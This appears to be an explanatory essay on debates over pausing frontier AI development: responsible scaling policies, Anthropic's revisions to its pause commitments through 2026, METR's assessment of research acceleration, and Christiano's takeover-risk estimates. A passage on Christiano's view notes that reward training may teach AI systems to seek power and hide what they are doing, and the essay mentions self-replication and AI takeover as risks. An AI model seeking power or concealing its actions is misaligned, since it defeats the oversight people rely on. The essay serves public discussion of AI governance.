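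Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made a harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), published the same day as Christiano's post. They wrote that many safety researchers privately believed AGI development should already have stopped but publicly endorsed RSPs, which they considered more feasible. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They said that AI companies used the researchers' silence against anyone who called for a stop, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the company's RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position.

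Leahy and Alfour singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", and said that anyone who held this belief could prove them wrong by stating it publicly. Christiano largely did so in a post that day. He replied that he had never hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of slowing down. He often said that building AI later would lower the risk, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

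His reply has some support. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, reported that the group Control AI had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The group opposed RSPs, and its director also worked at Conjecture. The video shows that Christiano had been open about the danger, but not how clearly he had told policymakers that he would prefer a halt.

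Other readers thought the charge of lying went too far. One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 without being dishonest. Eli Tyre, who had recently interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating a grant, agreed with almost everything in the post except its framing. He thought many people in AI policy said true things, such as that AI might help to create biological weapons, but left out their greater fear of an AI takeover because mentioning it would damage their credibility. He was relying on impressions from private conversations and acknowledged that he was far from the policy work himself.

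Hubinger said he would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years, but he did not think it important to make everyone say the same. He wanted researchers to be clear with the public about the risk, without being forced to endorse a policy that would work in theory if they thought it a poor one to pursue in practice. He compared this with climate science, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that the danger was real, while pressure on them to call for an end to economic growth had hurt the cause.

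A reader answered that researchers could say a halt would solve the problem without campaigning for one. If they said this in the same document as the policy they were recommending, officials would at least know which policy the experts considered ideal. Hubinger thought this was too much nuance to convey to the general public. That objection is less convincing for detailed policy proposals, which were mainly where the reader wanted the statement included, because their audience can be expected to understand the distinction.

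ARC Evals partly accepted the criticism. It made its edit about a reliable global pause on 26 October, after readers worried about how the proposal would come across. The group also added a footnote on METR's site saying that its members' views varied and referring readers to statements by Christiano and Beth Barnes.

Barnes agreed with almost all of Christiano's post but was more willing to say that the world should stop. She accepted that a single company or country could defend continuing, but she did not think continuing was sensible for the world as a whole. She thought there was perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone could overcome the key limitations of existing AI agents with the right software and additional training. She wrote that if she ran the world, she would not be scaling up current systems or releasing them openly.

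### How two other supporters ranked the options

Holden Karnofsky, who had advised ARC Evals, set out his own position a few days later. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. His halt would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, the most useful hardware and important new algorithms. It would end when developers could clearly go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and another halt might follow soon afterwards. He thought the whole sequence could plausibly take decades. Like a conditional pause, Karnofsky's halt had a condition for resuming, but it would begin without waiting for a danger sign.

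He was less certain about partial pauses, and judged them by their political support. He thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until science could put limits on the risk. He thought this even if the law did nothing about hardware and other countries had not yet joined, because it would signal to them that the danger was serious. A pause by executive order seemed bad to him if it was enforced patchily and the next president was likely to reverse it. He held both opinions with little confidence. Like Christiano, he favoured RSPs because he expected far more people to agree on conditions for a pause than on an immediate one.

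Greenblatt put rough numbers on a similar ranking in his comments on the post by Leahy and Alfour, whom he criticised for treating a pause in scaling as a stop to all AI progress. He estimated the overall chance of doom at 35 per cent. His estimate was 25 per cent if an executive order paused scaling in 2024, 5 per cent if a law that year created a good regulator enforcing something like RSPs, and 3 per cent if strong international coordination stopped all AI-related progress for at least ten years, starting with hardware. He warned that he had not thought hard about these figures.

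On these numbers, the regulator lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and the strict global halt by 32. If campaigners could pursue only one, the halt would be the better goal only if it were more than 30/32, or about 94 per cent, as likely to come about as the regulator. But the figures don't isolate the effect of either policy, because they also reflect the kind of world in which it would be adopted. A world that coordinated on a ten-year halt, for example, would probably be handling AI more carefully in other ways too.

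The 5 per cent estimate also assumes that a government enforces the rules. In a later review of *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause unilaterally. He wrote that the hope for voluntary policies has to be that they build consensus or motivate work on protective measures.

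## Did the conditional pauses hold, and what do Christiano and METR say now?

Anthropic's conditional promise never led to a pause in training before the company withdrew it in February 2026. The promise pushed Anthropic to build the stricter ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. By then the company had loosened several rules that were supposed to trigger a pause.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

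In the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it changed how it would find out that it needed them. The change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic began testing every six months instead of every three and dropped the sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. A model's ability to copy itself and survive alone would lead to more tests instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. In March 2025, Anthropic also gave up its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below.

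Anthropic gave reasons for the changes and disclosed its lapses under the first version. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Still, the revised rules left more to the company's own judgement.

Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors. The first version allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency. Under the second, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the U.S. government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that this clause had made all of the company's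 commitments conditional in principle.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. ARC Evals had made the same argument for its escape clause, but Anthropic used it to drop the commitment before any emergency.

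Williams and Freund give a second reason, which is that a company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its first threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that threshold was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A pause had come to depend heavily on the company's own opinion, though this doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged the model.

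### When Anthropic would still delay

| Text | If protections are not ready | How competitors change this |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Pause | The developer may continue if rivals pose unacceptable risks and it has tried every other remedy |
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Pause | It may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Pause | It may weaken safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
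| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | No general promise to pause | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safety measures |

Version 3 promises a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work takes *T* months and the lead lasts *L* months, then

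promised delay ≤ min(*T*, *L*).

If the work needs twelve months and the lead lasts four, Anthropic may resume with eight months of work left to do.

In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a convincing safety case. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them, so a single careless competitor would free it from the obligation to delay. Neither situation looks likely now. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as very close to AI that improves itself, which would rule out a clear lead for either.

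Anthropic has some obligations regardless of what competitors do. It must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publish a roadmap of safety goals, and release a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If its case for continuing relies heavily on the danger from other companies' systems, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. ARC Evals' escape clause had also required this kind of candour. Anthropic now only recommends, for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop thieves backed by a powerful state.

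In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and called the addition a clarification. The sentence remains in version 3.4, in force since 8 July. Because it doesn't specify what would trigger a pause or what conditions would end one, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

### METR's assessment and the research threshold

The new policy soon faced a test. Under version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic measures progress as a multiple, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double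 speed, one year brings two years of progress, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and found that the report understated the acceleration.

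Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publicly contradict the company on a central question, which outsiders could not do in 2023. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, and METR cannot order a pause.

Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it told investors this, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

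Meeting the threshold does not start a pause unless one of the two competitor conditions also holds. On 30 November, though, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described it as a pause in general release. Such a pause limits misuse by customers but does not stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one. Anthropic's delay was also not obviously expensive, since its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

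### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 but was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He said the biggest change in version 3 was the end of the "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He argued that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and are likely to regret them. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this is an argument against ever making a binding commitment.

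Critics disputed the word "implied" by quoting the 2023 texts. Anthropic had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. When someone complained in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and quoted that promise. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some had said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

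Hubinger answered that he had only said where the policy drew its lines, and had not promised that they would never move. That is a fair reading of some of his comments, since the policy always allowed revisions. It is a weaker defence of his case for RSPs as a kind of pause, because a company that can move a line as it approaches it has committed to little. Hubinger now thinks people should put less weight on the theory behind RSPs. He had predicted that the commitments had a substantial chance of forcing a pause, but they had not forced one by the time Anthropic dropped them. Greenblatt's later view that companies probably would not pause alone has held up better.

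Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considered unworkable, but he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Williams and Freund were less critical. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that it would release riskier models and that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also argued that if the obstacle to pausing is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation.

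Hubinger is no less worried about the danger than he was. In a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

### Did the policies lead to regulation?

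Christiano had predicted that RSPs would make regulation easier, and the record partly supports him. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund write that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Mowshowitz, a much harsher critic of Anthropic, also credits its example with helping to bring about the two state laws.

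None of these laws sets a capability level at which every developer must stop training. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report regularly on catastrophic risks, but the developers write the frameworks themselves. The European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, which gives it more power over release than over training. Anthropic put its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so its RSP remained a voluntary promise it could rewrite.

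In 2023 Hubinger argued that a modest law would lead to a stronger one, while Campos thought it would take the stronger law's place. So far only modest laws have passed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. If Congress passed it, Hubinger's view would look much more plausible.

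### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Christiano's tone had changed by the time he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In his statement he put the risk of a permanent loss of human control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He warned that these figures were subjective and did not come from a model. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

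Christiano reasoned that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement in algorithms would produce more and better researchers, who would then find further improvements. He thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Meanwhile, developers train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which may teach the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing.

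He believed an acceptable level of risk would require domestic and international coordination. But he thought developers could do a lot alone, including slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence that outsiders could check. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

One researcher, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, responded by resigning from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential. The researcher thought AI companies had captured much of the safety community, and took Christiano's new post as a commitment not to speak honestly about them. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. Christiano gave a detailed explanation, which the commenter found reasonable, and said he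 held no OpenAI shares.

Others defended the move, arguing that some people should give up some of their freedom to speak publicly in order to influence powerful institutions from inside. How much influence he will have is uncertain. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds allow it. But one commenter observed that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any release.

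### A pause until laboratories are secure

Christiano went further on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 16 November, speaking as a private citizen. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He described the risk of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. His estimate had not necessarily risen since September, when it was 4 per cent, because 4 is proportionally closer to 10 than to 1.

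In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if development continues at full speed. If that is the chance of disaster once superintelligence exists, and the chance of superintelligence within the next year is 1/3, then the risk over that year from this route alone is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17 per cent. That is consistent with what Christiano told Patel.

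Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He expects that developers will need to slow down at some point during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself. If China or someone else can steal the models or methods, slowing down then would leave the technology with people who may not stop. A laboratory that waits for a clear danger sign before fixing its security may therefore be unable to pause effectively. This is a reason to pause early even if today's models are safe.

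Karnofsky disagrees on this point. According to Mowshowitz, he does not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its weights, even after AI has dramatically accelerated its research. Karnofsky's case is stronger if several companies are equally far along, because one company's pause then protects only its own secrets. Christiano's proposal avoids this problem if all the leading laboratories pause together.

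In 2023 Christiano thought the risk was low enough for a careful company to continue. He now thinks the risk is severe and the protections are not ready. So the pause he wants is still close to a conditional pause, but he believes developers have already met the conditions for pausing. It would also cause less of a hardware overhang than the Western ban on large training runs that he had doubts about in 2023, provided companies could keep using new chips while they stopped improving their algorithms.

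There is less agreement on when development could resume. Patel describes a pause until laboratories can secure their weights and secrets, while Mowshowitz describes one until both security and alignment are ready. Waiting for alignment as well could take much longer. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and part of his hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

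Amodei also wants to slow AI development, but not to stop it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability improvements so that safety work could keep up. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. If China refused, he wanted development to resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

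Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had defended a similar plan for a single company. The company stops its capability research, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no one else follows. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argued that such a pause is easier to start than a coordinated one because the company can define it to suit its own teams. It may even be easier than getting companies to promise to pause if the others do, since they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing.
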